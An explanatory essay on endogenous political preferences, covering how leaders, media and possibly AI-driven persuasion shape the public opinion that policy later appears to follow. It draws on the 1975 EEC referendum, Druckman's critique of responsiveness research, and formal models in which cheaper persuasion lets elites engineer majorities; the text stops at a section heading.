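# Endogenous preferences and AI persuasion: can leaders shape the public opinion they answer to?

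## Where citizens' preferences come from and why representation depends on it

An endogenous preference is a political preference formed or changed by the same political process that should respond to it. The idea matters in democratic theory because people often judge a democracy by whether its government does what citizens want. Politicians, parties, donors and media owners have long helped shape what citizens want, and the companies that run AI systems may now do so too. Where such influence is strong, policy can closely match public opinion even though citizens did little to direct that policy.

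### Britain's referendum of 1975

In June 1975 British voters decided whether to stay in the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union. On the eve of the parliamentary vote on entry in October 1971, 49% had been against joining and 30% in favour, according to a poll kept by the Archive of Market and Social Research. Britain joined anyway in 1973. Harold Wilson, who became prime minister again the following year, promised to renegotiate the terms of membership and then hold a referendum.

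In February 1975 the polling company Gallup found that 41% would vote to leave and 33% to stay. When it asked how people would vote if the government won new terms and said that staying was in Britain's interests, 50% chose staying and 22% leaving, according to History News Network's *Polling history*. British pollsters call this a "swing" of 18 points, the average of the 17-point rise for staying and the 19-point fall for leaving. Wilson announced new terms in March and recommended staying, much as the question had described. The other main party leaders agreed, and voters chose to stay by 67% to 33%.

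The 1975 referendum doesn't clearly show that leaders changed voters' minds. Encompass' *Lessons from the 1975 EU referendum* argues that most voters followed the advice of their party leaders, and the vote by party fits. In a postal study described on LSE's Brexit blog, 88% of Conservative supporters and 76% of Liberals said they had voted to stay, against 58% of supporters of Labour, whose government and party conference took opposite sides. But Gallup's question combined better terms with a recommendation, so its results don't separate voters who followed their leaders from those who would always have stayed on better terms. History & Policy points out that the lead for staying widened after the talks ended, and that earlier polls had already suggested a willingness to accept new terms.

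The government also tracked public opinion while trying to change it. The same unit wrote its pamphlet *Britain's New Deal in Europe* and reported to ministers on private polls, according to LSE's *A majority attained by fraud* (2016). It is also not clear that public demand produced the referendum. The journalist and pollster Peter Kellner later said that the decision to hold it "was wholly to do with holding the Labour Party together", in evidence that the House of Commons Library cites in *The 1974-75 UK Renegotiation of EEC Membership and Referendum* (2015). By March 1979, 60% of the public wanted to leave the EEC. Opinions that people adopt from leaders may well fade like that, but considered opinions may also fade after four disappointing years.

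### What changes when an opinion changes

A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as that leaving the EEC would raise food prices. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of something, such as warmth toward Europe. A preference ranks options, such as staying in the EEC over leaving it. An elite is a person or organisation with unusual power over policy or political communication, such as a prime minister, a newspaper owner or an AI company. Prior opinion is what citizens would want without a particular elite's influence. This is harder to determine than what they wanted last month, because last month's opinion already reflects earlier campaigns. Researchers have to estimate it, usually from people the influence did not reach.

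A voter can switch from wanting to leave the EEC to wanting to stay because she learns a fact, without changing what she cares about. She can also switch because her values change, for example if she comes to care less about national independence and more about trade. Or she can adopt the position of a leader she trusts, having learned nothing about the EEC except where that leader stands. Political scientists call this kind of signal from a leader an elite cue.

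These changes are easier to tell apart in theory than in a survey. In a 2009 poll on American schools, pollsters told some respondents that a recent study had found evidence that students learn more in charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. Support for charter schools rose by 14 percentage points, Education Week (2009) reported. The respondents seemed to have learned a fact, but they saw no data and took the study on trust. Andy Smarick, an education policy analyst, found the results unsurprising because, in his view, people know little about the details of education policy and follow those they believe know more. If he is right, a cue can be a kind of evidence, and its quality depends on whether the leader does know more and wants what the follower wants.

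In his New Year's speech at the start of 2011, the Danish prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen of the Liberal Party, proposed abolishing a popular early retirement scheme that his party had until then supported. Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021), in *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, surveyed the same panel of Danes about the scheme before and after the speech. Liberal voters' average support for abolition rose from 0.69 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, while supporters of other parties kept their opinions, according to Aarhus University's *When parties change their position, voters follow*. Facts about the public finances are the same for all voters, so this split suggests that Liberal voters were following their party's cue. But new information could also have produced the split, because voters hear more from their own party and believe more of what it tells them.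 Slothuus himself thinks the parties were informing their voters rather than getting them to follow blindly.

### Wants first, government second

Most accounts of representation set these questions aside. In *Polyarchy* (1971), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that a key characteristic of democracy is a government's "continuing responsiveness" to what its citizens want, with every citizen counting equally. For a government to stay responsive, he argued, citizens need unimpaired opportunities to formulate their preferences, to express them to one another and to the government, and to have them weighed equally. Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) is still the usual starting point for work on the subject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, it treats representation as a relation between principal and agent. Voters authorise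 someone to act for them and can remove that person for acting against their wishes.

Democratic control means citizens' own causal influence over what government does. Responsiveness to public opinion is a weak test of it, because leaders may have shaped the opinion they respond to. Similarly, if a lawyer persuades a client to want a settlement and then obtains one, the client may be pleased, and the advice may have been good, but her satisfaction doesn't show that she was in charge. Some theorists, including Lisa Disch, reply that representation never required citizens' wants to exist before politics begins.

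Dahl thought people need certain institutions to form preferences at all, including freedom of expression, alternative sources of information and the right of political leaders to compete for support. On this view, leaders will try to shape opinion, and citizens are protected by having several leaders who compete. His definition of democracy still leaves open how democratic a government is when it responds faithfully to preferences it has largely created.

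### Doubts older than television

Walter Lippmann, an American journalist who had watched governments manage news in the First World War, argued in *Public Opinion* (1922) that leaders often pretend to have uncovered a programme that already existed in the minds of their public. When they believe this, he wrote, they are usually deceiving themselves. People do have feelings of their own, such as that prices are too high or that some foreign country is a menace, but these feelings do not determine which policy to adopt. A leader first voices them, so that the crowd recognises him as one of its own, and then attaches a programme that needs only a loose emotional link to what people felt. Officials also control access to the facts, and must decide what to release with some idea of what the public ought to know. Lippmann called the result the manufacture of consent, which he described as an old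 art that psychological research was improving.

He also saw that leaders' influence has limits. They have the most freedom where a policy's burdens are distant, hidden or postponed, as in foreign affairs. A government can persuade a nation that higher freight rates will make the railways prosper, but whether shoppers pay the resulting higher price for a new hat depends on how much they want it.

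Edward Bernays, a founder of the public relations profession, practised the same art and approved of it. His 1928 book *Propaganda* says that "we are governed, our minds are molded, our tastes formed" largely by men we have never heard of, and presents this as a logical result of democratic organisation. Two decades later, *The Engineering of Consent* compared the work to building a bridge. The engineer takes stock of money, staff and time, studies the subject, sets an objective, and researches what moves the public and whom it listens to, before choosing themes and creating events that newspapers will report. Bernays called this "the very essence of the democratic process", since the alternative to winning consent is compelling it. He conceded that demagogues could use the techniques just as successfully, and his remedy was for responsible leaders to outmanoeuvre them. This offers little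 protection, because it leaves the leaders to decide which of them are responsible.

In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that people have definite wishes about their families, their work and their street, and about national questions that affect their own finances. On more distant questions, their sense of reality fades. The typical citizen puts less disciplined effort into a political problem than into a game of bridge, so groups with their own agendas can shape public opinion. The result is largely "not a genuine but a manufactured will", a product of politics rather than its driving force. Schumpeter thought advertising works the same way, except that customers eventually stop buying a bad cigarette however well it is advertised, whereas voters can rarely try out a foreign policy and then choose another.

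Ingham (2016), in *Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy*, separates two claims in Schumpeter's argument: that citizens have no will on most issues, and that any will they do have is not independently theirs. Ingham accepts much of both claims but argues that popular rule is still possible, provided competition prevents any one group from dominating opinion. Schumpeter acknowledged in a footnote that even genuine wishes are products of past influences, including propaganda. This makes genuine will hard to distinguish from manufactured will, and he did not think the distinction could be applied in every case.

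The Danish evidence suggests that public opinion can also be manufactured on more issues than he thought. He expected voters to know their own minds on pocketbook questions. Unemployment benefit and early retirement are such questions, yet voters still moved with their parties, though a Liberal in a secure job may not have felt that either cut affected her. Nemčok and colleagues (2025) suggest that voters who adjust their views in this way have no reason to punish their party, which could help explain why researchers have struggled to find electoral penalties for parties that cut welfare. By contrast, the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, concludes from opinion on war and terrorism that the public is not easily manipulated on such salient issues, and that leaders and media often find it easier to cater to existing fears than to change them.

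The philosopher John Dewey agreed with Lippmann more than their later reputation as opponents suggests. He called *Public Opinion* "the most effective indictment of democracy as currently conceived ever penned", as Bernard notes, but he doubted its remedy, which gave experts a larger role. In *The Problem of Method*, a chapter of *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), Dewey accepts that people's beliefs and purposes come from the society they live in, so citizens have no will formed apart from society for government to obey. They still have knowledge that experts lack, because the person who wears the shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker is the better judge of how to fix it. Rulers who stop hearing about citizens' problems become a class with its own interests.

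Dewey therefore cared less about where a majority's opinion originated than about how it became the majority opinion: whether there was debate beforehand, whether the larger side made concessions, and whether the minority had a chance to win next time. He thought the public's essential need was better "methods and conditions of debate, discussion and persuasion". This approach avoids having to find a public will that nobody has shaped, a difficulty Schumpeter's footnote had shown. But Dewey does not specify how good the debate must be. Britain in 1975 had two funded campaigns and open argument in Parliament, but the government also sent every household a pamphlet supporting one side.

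### Persuading, manipulating and faking

Persuasion is changing someone's attitude or behaviour by communication, whether or not the reasons offered are good. Manipulation works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, and writers disagree about where it begins. According to Wikipedia's *Robert A. Dahl*, Dahl placed "manipulative persuasion", lying or misleading to get someone to act, below more honest influence but above bribery, threats and force. A test for lies alone would miss much of what worried people about Bernays, who wrote of controlling the masses "without their knowing about it", as quoted in Law & Liberty. A campaign can do that using only true statements. A note at the top of the 1975 ballot paper mentioned that the government had renegotiated Britain's terms. This was true and probably won votes, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it belonged there.

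Faked opinion is a different problem from shaped opinion. Someone who runs thousands of automated accounts, or sends a legislator letters from invented constituents, gives a false report of what people want without necessarily changing anyone's preferences. In Dahl's terms, the fraud corrupts the signifying of preferences but not their formulation. Better checks can in principle expose it by showing that the letter writers do not exist. Such checks do not help with shaped opinion, because the people are real and mean what they say.

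### How to read an effect size

Claims that a speech, an advertisement or a chatbot changed people's opinions rest on comparing people who were exposed to it with people who were not. A randomised experiment assigns people to these two groups by chance. With enough people, the groups will be alike on average in age, party, temperament and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. Any later difference between them, beyond what chance would produce, was therefore caused by the message. Survey experiments do this with recruited participants who answer questions about their views, while field experiments do it in people's everyday lives.

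Slothuus and Bisgaard compared Danish voters whose party had switched positions with similar voters whose party had not. Because the parties did not switch at random, their conclusion depends on the assumption that both groups' opinions would otherwise have changed in the same way. In one of their two cases, the surveys were less than two months apart, which left little time for other events to affect the results.

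Slothuus and Bisgaard put the effect at around 15 percentage points on both issues. A percentage-point effect is the difference between two groups' averages on a 0–100 scale, or between the shares of each group that hold a view. A rise in support from 40% to 44% is four percentage points, but a 10% increase in the number of supporters. A 15-point rise in an average could mean that everyone became slightly more supportive or that a minority switched from strong opposition to strong support. Liberal voters already averaged 69 out of 100 in favour of abolishing early retirement before the speech, so as a group they did not change sides, although Slothuus and Bisgaard report that some initial opponents did.

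Studies that use different scales often report effects in standard deviations instead. The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. If opinions on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 30, a six-point effect is 0.2 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the message would then score higher than about 58% of those who did not, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. The same six points would be a larger effect in standard deviations on an issue where people mostly agree, because the spread is smaller.

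Neither unit measures how many people an influence reaches or how long it lasts. A message that moves its audience by ten points but reaches only one voter in a hundred shifts the whole electorate by a tenth of a point.

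## Why responsiveness does not show control when leaders shape opinion

Political scientists usually compare policy with public opinion by measuring either congruence, the degree to which policy matches majority opinion at a given time, or responsiveness, the degree to which policy changes with public opinion. A government can have either without the other. If voters want income tax cut from 40% to 20% and the government responds by cutting it to 35%, the policy is responsive but not congruent. If a health minister introduces a smoking ban for reasons of her own and 60% of voters favour it, the policy is congruent but not responsive.

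Democratic control requires that public opinion influence policy, not just match it. The American political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page concluded that ordinary citizens often get the policies they want because richer people want the same ones. They described such citizens as "coincident beneficiaries rather than causes of the victory", a phrase Gilens repeated in a later defence of their work, *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* (2015).

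Policy can follow public opinion without the public controlling it. Coincidence is less likely when opinion changes and policy then follows, so responsiveness seems to be better evidence of control than agreement alone, but the political theorist Samuel Bagg (2026) lists several other explanations. Voters may elect politicians who resemble them and would have acted the same way without pressure. People may come to endorse whatever the government enacts, or take their opinions from politicians in the first place. Or something else may shape both opinion and policy, such as an elite faction that influences the news and the programmes of all the main parties.

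When leaders shape opinion, a match between policy and public opinion does not show that the public controls policy, for two reasons. A leader may settle on a policy and then campaign until the public agrees, so public opinion had no effect on the decision. Or he may follow the polls when they reflect what he and his party told voters a year earlier. Public opinion then does affect policy, but he partly shaped that opinion himself.

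### Druckman's argument

In *Pathologies of Studying Public Opinion, Political Communication, and Democratic Responsiveness* (2013), James Druckman argues that political scientists overlooked this problem because two groups of them ignored each other's work. Researchers who study responsiveness take survey answers as given and check whether legislators' votes or new laws agree with them. In effect, they compare a government that follows those answers with one that ignores them, leaving out a government that follows answers it helped to produce. Druckman quotes a 2011 review of the field by Robert Shapiro, which reports strong effects of opinion on policy but openly sets aside how far leaders and the media influence opinion. Researchers who study opinion, however, have shown for decades that the media, politicians and events shape it.

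One reply is that governments should respond only to opinions of good quality. Druckman considers five common marks of quality: whether opinions rest on information, are consistent with one another, express deeper values, follow strong arguments, and follow a party the voter has reason to trust. He finds that political communication affects all five. People get most of their political information from the media and from conversation. When parties move further apart, their supporters' opinions become more consistent, because voters learn from the parties which positions go together. Public debate affects which of their values people apply to an issue such as gay rights.

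One of Druckman's own experiments shows why even a firm, consistent opinion may be a poor guide to what someone wanted beforehand. He and his colleagues gave participants one strong argument about universal health care, either that it would reduce inequality or that it would be expensive, and a month later gave them the opposite argument. Participants who had read nothing else on the subject in between had forgotten the first argument and sided with the second. Others had reread the first argument in the second and third weeks, or had chosen their own reading, which they mostly used to find more support for it. Both of these groups rejected the opposing argument. Because the researchers assigned the first argument at random, Druckman concludes that these two groups would have held the opposite opinion just as firmly if the order had been reversed.

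Researchers who defend the use of polls have often argued that random errors in individual answers tend to cancel out across thousands of people, leaving a meaningful public opinion. Druckman replies that the errors are often not random. A campaign that reaches everyone pushes many people in the same direction, and a larger sample does not remove that push.

Druckman goes further than his evidence when he says that preferences independent of communication "do not exist". His experiments show that messages can move opinions, but people may still have wants that limit how far their opinions move. He also cites research that found much more stable opinions by averaging answers to several questions on the same policy, which suggests that crude measurement causes some of the apparent instability. In another of his experiments, about a proposed state-owned casino, support was 41% greater among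 people who read one strong argument, about its economic benefits, than among people who read two weak ones. So people don't simply accept whatever they hear most often. This is only mildly reassuring, because "strong" means that test readers found the argument compelling, and other studies suggest that readers tend to find frightening and emotional arguments compelling.

The difficulty for research on responsiveness remains even if people have preferences of their own. It arises whenever leaders move opinion part of the way toward their own position, and a small model shows how much the size of that shift matters.

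### A numerical example

Suppose that on every issue citizens have a prior opinion and an elite has a position, E, both measured as support for a policy from 0 to 100. The elite's messages move opinion a fraction k of the way from prior opinion to E. What people then tell pollsters is:

stated opinion = (1 − k) × prior opinion + k × E

If k is 0, persuasion has no effect, and if k is 1, people repeat the elite's position, E. Suppose the government always enacts E and ignores the public. If prior opinion on an issue is 30 and E is 80, policy will be 80. With k at 0.5, stated opinion will be 55, so more people will support the policy than oppose it.

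A researcher would look at many issues and calculate a correlation, which is 0 when two quantities have no tendency to rise and fall together and 1 when they do so perfectly. Assume that prior opinion and E are unrelated across issues and equally variable, each with a variance of 1. The only part of stated opinion that varies with policy is then k × E, so the covariance of policy and stated opinion is k. The variance of stated opinion is (1 − k)² + k². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

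k / √((1 − k)² + k²)

| k | Stated opinion when prior opinion is 30 and E is 80 | Correlation of policy with stated opinion | Correlation of policy with prior opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 70 | 0.97 | 0 |

Citizens have no control over policy on any issue in this table, because policy would have been the same if they had wanted something different. Yet when k is 0.5, a researcher who fits a straight line to the data will find that policy rises by exactly one point for each one-point rise in stated opinion, which looks like perfect responsiveness.

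The same correlation can arise without any persuasion. If k is 0 but the elite's positions have a correlation of 0.71 with prior opinion, policy will have that correlation too. Voters may have chosen leaders who agreed with them, which would be a form of control, or the agreement may be luck. Data on opinion and policy alone can't show whether the correlation came from voters' choice of leaders, luck or persuasion.

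The example so far describes a leader who ignores the public while persuading it. Now let the government take polls seriously, so that policy is 0.6 × stated opinion + 0.4 × E, and keep k at 0.5. A careful researcher who measures the elite's position and holds it fixed will find that policy changes by 0.6 points for each point of stated opinion. That figure is correct, and it seems to give the public more weight than the elite. But half of stated opinion came from the elite. Substituting the formula for stated opinion gives:

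policy = 0.3 × prior opinion + 0.7 × E

If some event makes citizens want 10 points more of a policy, stated opinion rises by five points and policy by three. If the elite wants 10 points more, policy rises by seven, four directly and three because the public has been persuaded. Holding the elite's position fixed removes its direct influence on policy but leaves the influence that passes through the public. A researcher who could not measure the elite's position would do worse, finding that policy rises by a full point for each point of stated opinion.

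### Why it doesn't help to check which came first

If public opinion usually changes before policy does, this timing may seem to rule out policy as the cause. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien uses this evidence in the main essay of a debate in the *Journal of Public Policy*. Ryan (2026) explains in *A forum on representation and responsiveness in public policy* that Wlezien finds a surprising amount of agreement between what the public wants and what it gets, in contrast to more pessimistic recent work.

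Bagg replies that the order of events rules out only the crudest kinds of reverse causation. In the example above, the elite might settle on its position in January, campaign through the spring and pass a law in the autumn. Opinion would change before policy, just as it would if the government were following the public. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would need to know what leaders wanted before opinion changed and estimate what opinion would have been without their influence.

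Bagg claims that wealthy and powerful elites "can and do" use their resources in this way, by influencing which social identities people care about and what people with those identities are supposed to think. He cites many experiments on group identity and historical work on how dominant groups have kept their power. This evidence makes it plausible that elites shape a good deal of opinion, but it doesn't provide a value of k for any particular policy. It therefore supports his claim that responsiveness could have a suspect origin better than it supports his doubts about the democratic value of responsiveness in general.

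### The Iraq War and the tax cuts of 2001

George W. Bush's first-term decisions to invade Iraq and cut income taxes show how hard it is to apply these distinctions to real policies. Gilens's *Under the Influence* uses thousands of national survey questions from 1964 to 2006 to measure the public's influence by how closely Americans' policy preferences matched what the government later did. By this measure, the public had unusually strong influence in Bush's early years in office. The war had wide public backing at first, and majorities at all income levels supported the tax cuts.

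Larry Bartels, a political scientist who had found similar inequalities in the US Senate, answered him in the magazine Boston Review. Bartels argued that the Bush administration had done at least as much to shape opinion on Iraq as to respond to it. He relied on the political scientist Gary Jacobson, who traced support for the war to two false beliefs. One was that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which Bartels thinks was plausible at the time. The other, which had much less basis, was that Saddam Hussein was involved in the attacks of 11 September 2001. Jacobson found that the administration had encouraged both beliefs while campaigning for the war.

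The match between opinion and policy is therefore weak evidence that citizens chose the war. If 65% of them supported it, and 20 points of this support depended on the administration's claims, prior opinion would have been 45%. Gilens's method would count the war as responsive, even though most people would not have supported it without those claims. The 20 points are invented, however, and Bartels offers no estimate. Some Americans would have believed that Iraq had such weapons whatever the White House said, and leaders may have been catering to existing fears, as the Cato Institute suggests they often do. The case gives good reason to suspect that k is large, but it does not show how large.

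In *Abandoning the Middle*, Hacker and Pierson (2005) found that the tax cuts Gilens counts as popular were at odds with majority preferences. Bartels thinks both findings are right. Supporters of the cuts often outnumbered opponents by two to one or more, but most Americans would have preferred smaller cuts, with less going to the rich. He concludes that policymakers responded to the parts of public opinion that suited them.

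A government can do this without changing anyone's mind by choosing which proposal to put forward. If a voter's ideal tax cut is $600 and she wants to get as close to that as possible, she will support a $1,000 cut over nothing, because it misses her ideal by $400 rather than $600. She will support any cut below $1,200 if the alternative is no cut. A poll that asks only whether people favour the government's plan will count her as a satisfied supporter. Barbara Sinclair's *Preferences Are Overrated*, another reply to Gilens, raises the related problem that poll questions seldom mention the trade-offs policymakers face, and gives the Bush tax cuts as an example.

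Hacker and Pierson also argue that politicians designed the tax cuts to distort how the public saw the cuts, set the future political agenda and make a backlash less likely. If so, k includes the effect of a policy's design as well as the effect of speeches and advertisements, because people also form opinions from a law's visible features, and the politicians who write it decide which features are visible.

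Many citizens may have had little prior opinion to distort. In 2002 the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey, asked people whether they favoured or opposed the previous year's tax cuts or hadn't thought about them. Bartels reports that 40% hadn't thought about them, although experts put the stakes in the trillions of dollars. Among people who did have a view, it was often unconnected to their opinions about equality or about how much tax the rich should pay. This fits Schumpeter's claim that people have no definite will on many national questions, and it is a problem for the model, which assumes that everyone starts with an opinion that can be represented by a number.

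Leaders can shape opinion by withholding facts as well as by supplying them. The extension of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, to cover prescription drugs was also broadly popular. But the administration illegally suppressed an official report on the extension's likely cost, according to Bartels, and the law barred the government from negotiating drug prices. People who approved of the idea were judging a law without information that the government had.

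Gilens attributes the good match between policy and public preferences in those years to political competition. Bush had lost the popular vote, Congress was more closely divided than at any time in the previous half-century, and both parties needed to court the public. An insecure government can adopt policies the public already favours, but it also has more reason to persuade the public to favour its own policies, and Gilens's measure rises in both cases. His explanation is the better fit for what happened after Republicans won firmer control in the 2004 election, when policy over the next two years had no discernible relationship to public preferences at any income level. If the earlier match had come mainly from persuasion, one would have to explain why the administration became less persuasive, or stopped trying to persuade, just as its majority grew.

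The journalist Matthew Yglesias drew a more sweeping conclusion in *Holding Politicians Accountable*. Gilens found that responsiveness was highest in 2001–2004 and lowest in the mid-1960s, when Congress created Medicare and expanded federal aid to schools. Yglesias considers the policies of the mid-1960s far better and infers that responsiveness can't matter much. His argument is about the quality of government and doesn't settle whether citizens control it, since citizens with complete control could still choose badly. Bartels did not go as far as Yglesias. He accepted Gilens's view that citizens should influence policy, and objected only that responsiveness is a partial and often problematic measure of that influence.

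### What unresponsive policy shows

If leaders can shape opinion, a mismatch between opinion and policy is in one respect more informative than a match. Persuasion moves stated opinion toward what leaders want, so if most people still oppose a policy after leaders have argued for it, opposition was probably even greater beforehand. In the example, if stated support is 40, k is 0.2 and the elite position is 80, support would have been only 30 without the elite's messages.

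Governments sometimes act against public opinion. Gilens reports that 90% of poor Americans, and about three-quarters of the middle class and the affluent, opposed the loosening of immigration laws in 1965. Bartels's earlier study of American tax and wage policy, *Tale of Two Tax Cuts*, found that even strong and stable public preferences may go unmet for decades when they conflict with the ideology of those in power.

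The inference is weaker when the people shaping opinion are outside government. If an industry spends heavily to turn voters against a new tax and the government introduces it anyway, the policy conflicts with what voters now say they want but may be close to what they wanted before the campaign. Governments can also have good reasons to refuse a majority, such as when the majority wants to take away a minority's rights. Scudder and Grillos (2026), who also replied to Wlezien, therefore see a red flag about how a government makes decisions when its policy is consistently at odds with public opinion, or with the opinion of a particular minority, but not when it passes a single unpopular law.

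They also argue that some influence of politics on preferences is healthy. Citizens who listen to one another and to their representatives may learn facts or come to accept other people's needs, and their opinions ought to change when they do. Gilens notes that support for civil rights legislation grew during the early 1960s, and most of the bills had solid backing at all income levels by the time they passed. If politicians' arguments contributed to that growth, they raised k just as the claims about Saddam Hussein did, because k measures only how far opinion moved toward the elite's position, not whether the reasons were true.

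Someone who changes her mind for good reasons can properly want policy to follow her new opinion, so the 0.3 in the second version of the example should not be read as the public's rightful share and the rest as wrongly taken from it. Druckman defines manipulation as moving people's preferences against their interests, and admits that those interests are hard to establish. Lisa Disch, whose work he draws on, holds that people form coherent preferences through competing leaders' messages, which would make a low k a strange goal. According to Sabl's *The Two Cultures of Democratic Theory* (2015), most normative theorists don't use responsiveness as their standard.

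### How large k would have to be

The formula also shows a limit to what persuasion can explain. If prior opinion is unrelated to the elite's position, a k of 0.2 produces a correlation of only 0.24. To produce a correlation of 0.5 by persuasion alone, leaders would have to move average opinion about 37% of the way to their own position on issue after issue. Small effects can't make an indifferent government look highly responsive, although they can strengthen a correlation that has other causes.

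In the Danish case, the Liberal Party's switch on early retirement moved its voters by about 15 points, roughly half the way from their earlier average to full support for abolition. If full support counts as the party's position, k for these voters was about 0.5. Only Liberal voters followed the party, however, so if they had made up a quarter of the electorate, average Danish opinion would have moved by less than four points.

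How long the influence lasts also matters, because k has to be large when politicians decide. In Druckman's health care experiment, an argument that people read once no longer affected their opinions a month later, but the effect of one they read repeatedly, or chose to follow up, persisted despite a direct challenge. A leader who can repeat a message until the vote, to people who seek out more of the same, may have a much larger k than a single speech would suggest.

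## Formal models of leaders who can change what the public wants

The example above treats k, the fraction of the way that leaders move opinion toward their own position, as a fixed number. In practice, leaders decide how hard to campaign. A prime minister who cares little about a policy, or faces overwhelming opposition to it, may not try to win the public over. In formal models, the leader weighs the benefits of changing public opinion against the effort and resources required, then chooses how much to change it.

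In most economic models of elections, leaders cannot change what voters want. In the tradition that follows Anthony Downs's work of 1957, voters have fixed preferences and parties adapt to them, much as firms adapt to customers' tastes. But Downs himself, as quoted by the political scientist Hugh Ward, wrote that parties "will also attempt to move voters towards their own location". Ward complains that later modellers largely lost sight of this. In *Exogenous Voter Preferences and Parties with State Power* (1981), Dunleavy and Ward had already criticised the economic theories of party competition from within. In *Endogenous Preferences and the Study of Institutions* (1993), Gerber and Jackson built a model in which people revise their preferences as they learn. They found that the link between Americans' party loyalties and their views on civil rights and Vietnam changed at about the time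 the parties changed their positions.

AI has revived interest in the question, because it may make persuasion much cheaper.

### A government that needs a majority

Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, considers an elite that can enact a policy only if the public supports it. There are two options, such as building nuclear power stations or not building them, and a share p of the public supports building. In each period the following happens:

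1. Events such as a jump in gas prices determine which option the elite now prefers. It knows how likely each preference is in future periods, but not which it will have.
2. The elite can pay to change p.
3. The majority's option becomes policy. If support is exactly 50%, the elite chooses.

The elite receives a benefit, H, whenever it gets the policy it wants. The cost of persuasion depends on how far the elite moves p and is the same in both directions. It is also convex, meaning that each extra point adds more to the cost than the one before. Opinion then stays where it is until someone moves it again.

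In the final period the elite has no future to plan for, so it will either leave opinion alone or move support to exactly 50%, since going further would cost more and gain nothing. It will move support only if reaching 50% costs less than H.

Suppose that H is 4 and that moving support by x costs 100x², where a 10-point move is an x of 0.1. If 35% of the public supports nuclear power and the elite wants to build, it has to move opinion by 15 points. This costs 2.25 and leaves a gain of 1.75. If only 20% support it, the 30-point move would cost 9, and the elite gives up. It breaks even at 20 points, so it can profitably bring support to 50% from anywhere between 30% and 70%. (The upper half of this range applies when the elite doesn't want to build and most people do.)

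If AI cuts the cost to a quarter, 25x², the elite breaks even at 40 points instead.

| Cost of moving support by x | Cost of reaching 50% from 35% | Cost of reaching 50% from 20% | Range in which persuasion pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100x² | 2.25 | 9 | 30% to 70% |
| 25x² | 0.56 | 2.25 | 10% to 90% |

Below 16x² the range covers everything. A government could then profitably win over half the public even if everyone started out opposed.

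### Why a single elite prefers a divided public

An elite that plans for the future has a reason to change opinion even if most people already agree with it. Suppose 60% of people support nuclear power and the elite wants to build plants. One more period follows, which matters to the elite as much as this one, and there is a 50% chance that the elite will want the opposite policy by then. The cost is again 100x².

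If the elite does nothing now, it gets its policy free. But if its preference then reverses, it must pay 1 to bring support down from 60% to 50%, so its expected cost is 0.5. It does better by reducing support to about 57% now. This costs 0.11 and lowers the expected later cost to 0.22, for a total of 0.33. So the elite spends money to weaken support for a policy that it favours and is about to enact.

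Kunievsky calls this tendency a "polarization pull" and proves that it holds over any number of periods. An elite with no rival either leaves opinion alone or moves it closer to an even split. Once support reaches 50%, the elite keeps it there because it can adopt either policy at any time without persuading anyone. The pull is stronger when persuasion takes fewer resources, when the stakes are higher, and when the elite cares more about the future. It is weaker when the elite already has the policy it expects to want later, since it has less reason to prepare for a change of mind.

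Kunievsky uses "polarization" to mean only how evenly the public divides between two options. A country where each half mildly prefers its own side therefore counts as more polarised than one split 80–20 whose sides detest each other. Kunievsky acknowledges that other researchers define the term by hostility or by the distance between groups. The proof concerns close divisions, and a leader would not necessarily have to anger people to create one.

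The elite in the model does not have to be selfish. A well-meaning government that wanted to respond quickly to events would have the same reason to keep opinion near 50%, but it would be treating public agreement as an obstacle to good policy.

### Why rivals may build large majorities

In the second version of the model, two elites alternate in office and always want opposite policies. An evenly divided public is less attractive to a government that will soon lose power, because its successor can use the division too.

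Suppose again that 60% support nuclear power, that the first government wants to build, and that its rival will govern in the final period. If the first government leaves opinion alone, it gains 4 now and nothing later. By then, the rival will either want to build, and already have a majority for it, or want to cancel the programme, and spend 1 to lower support to 50% so that it can. The two always disagree, so in both cases the first government will oppose the policy its rival carries out.

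The first government can protect itself by spending 1 to raise support to 70%. Reversing that majority would cost its rival 4, which is all the rival could gain, so the majority survives. The first government may still regret this, since it has an even chance of turning against nuclear power itself, and the majority would then help its rival. The protection is therefore worth 2 on average. The first government expects 5 if it builds the larger majority and 4 if it does nothing. Kunievsky calls such a position a "semi-lock". Without a rival, an elite starting at 60% would have lowered support to 57% instead of raising it to 70%.

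Cheaper persuasion makes such majorities harder to build. At a cost of 25x², the first government would need 90% support to deter its rival. Getting there from 60% would cost 2.25, more than the protection is worth, so the government leaves opinion at 60%. Below 16x², no majority is safe. Kunievsky's 600-period simulations of rivalry show a similar pattern. Large majorities can persist when persuasion is expensive, because neither side finds it worthwhile to break them up, but opinion converges on an even split when persuasion is cheap. The simulations cover only particular costs and benefits, so they are less general than the proof for a single elite.

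If this is right, a large and stable majority isn't good evidence that citizens reached their view independently, because a former government may have built that majority to restrict its successor.

### Perfect congruence with little control

In Kunievsky's model, policy never contradicts a majority, because an elite that wants an unpopular policy must first raise support for it to 50%. Congruence between policy and majority opinion is therefore perfect, however much the elite steers that opinion.

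Suppose the elite wants to enact a policy on each of many issues, and that support for these policies before any persuasion is spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The elite and the majority then disagree on half of the issues. In the final-period example with a cost of 100x², the elite gives way when support is below 30%, which is 60% of the cases where they disagree. At 25x², it gives way only when support is below 10%, or 20% of those cases. A researcher who compared policy with opinion polls would find no difference between the two situations, although the public wins three times as many disagreements when the cost is higher.

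Public opinion constrains this elite, unlike the one in the correlation example, which ignored the public. Citizens have some control only because changing their minds is expensive, and they lose that control as persuasion gets cheaper.

Prior opinion also becomes harder to identify over many periods, because even a government that did not change public opinion could be following a majority that its predecessors created.

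### How much depends on the assumptions

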